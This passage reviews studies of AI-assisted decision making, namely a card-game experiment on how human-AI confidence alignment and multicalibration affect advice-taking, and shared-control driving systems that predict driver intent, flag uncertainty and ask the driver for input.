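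*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a controlled experiment in which 703 people played a card game. In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. The player then saw an AI's probability of red and could change the guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated by design. The researchers varied how well players' confidence aligned with the AI's by biasing which cards some players saw.

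Players whose first guesses were wrong switched to the best guess more often in the better-aligned groups than in the worst-aligned group, by at least 15 percentage points. However, the AI told every group the same things, and only the players' own knowledge differed. In the worst-aligned group, the biased cards pulled players towards the AI's view. If the AI gave a low probability to a pile that was mostly red, these players also tended to see too many black cards, so they rarely had a reason to reconsider. This supports Zhang and colleagues' earlier explanation that advice helps little when the person and the machine make the same mistakes.

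A fourth group gives a cleaner test of realignment. These players saw cards biased in the same way as the worst-aligned group's, but the researchers had adjusted the AI's probabilities with multicalibration. That cut the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12, but raised the share of best final guesses by only about 2 percentage points, far less than giving people different information did. The evidence for this gain was strong for players who had started with the best guess and weak for those who had not.

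The benefit of an adjustment may not last, because the person's own confidence can shift as they use the advice. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) investigates whether that confidence moves towards the confidence the AI states. If it does, a doctor who says they are "highly confident" after a year with the program may mean something different than when its designers collected their data, and the designers would have to calibrate the program again.

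### Sharing control of a car

A car that shares control with its driver has to judge the driver's intentions as well as its own plans. *Uncertainty-Aware Driver Trajectory Prediction at Urban Intersections* (Huang, McGill and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that predicts where the driver is about to steer, so that the car can intervene if the path is dangerous. A second network estimates how reliable each prediction is. The system identified uncertain cases with 82% accuracy on 30 hours of driving in three US cities.

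That figure is less reassuring if bad predictions are rare. Suppose 5% of predictions are badly wrong, and the car flags 82% of those and 18% of the good ones. In 100 predictions, it would flag about four bad ones and 17 good ones. If the car never stepped in after a flag, it would avoid most interventions based on bad predictions, but it would also leave the driver without help in many cases where its prediction was good.

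In *SAFe-Copilot* (Nguyen, Aasi and colleagues, 2025), a car asks the driver for input when it is uncertain about its plan. Its planner proposes several paths at each moment. An uncertainty score measures how much the paths differ and how much their average changes from one moment to the next, and the car asks for input when the score passes a threshold. If the driver steers or brakes, a model that interprets images and text infers the driver's intention. The model then chooses the driver's plan, the car's plan or a combination.

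In a survey based on 40 simulated scenarios, participants agreed with 92% of the system's choices. The researchers also report that asking for input when uncertain substantially reduced collisions in a separate simulator test. These results are promising for combining the two plans, but agreeing with a choice in a survey is easier than taking part in it at speed. The score is also not a calibrated probability of failure. If every proposed path depends on the same wrong prediction, the paths will agree and the car won't ask for input.

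The driver also needs time to respond. In the experiment by Kunze and colleagues, even drivers with the display took about two seconds to touch the controls. A car at 70 mph travels about 65 metres in that time. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) recorded 41 drivers in a simulator to study the seconds after that, when their mental state changes quickly and the risk is higher. A car that waits until it is nearly certain of trouble will alert the driver too late, but alerting on weaker evidence causes more false alarms, and drivers may learn to ignore them.
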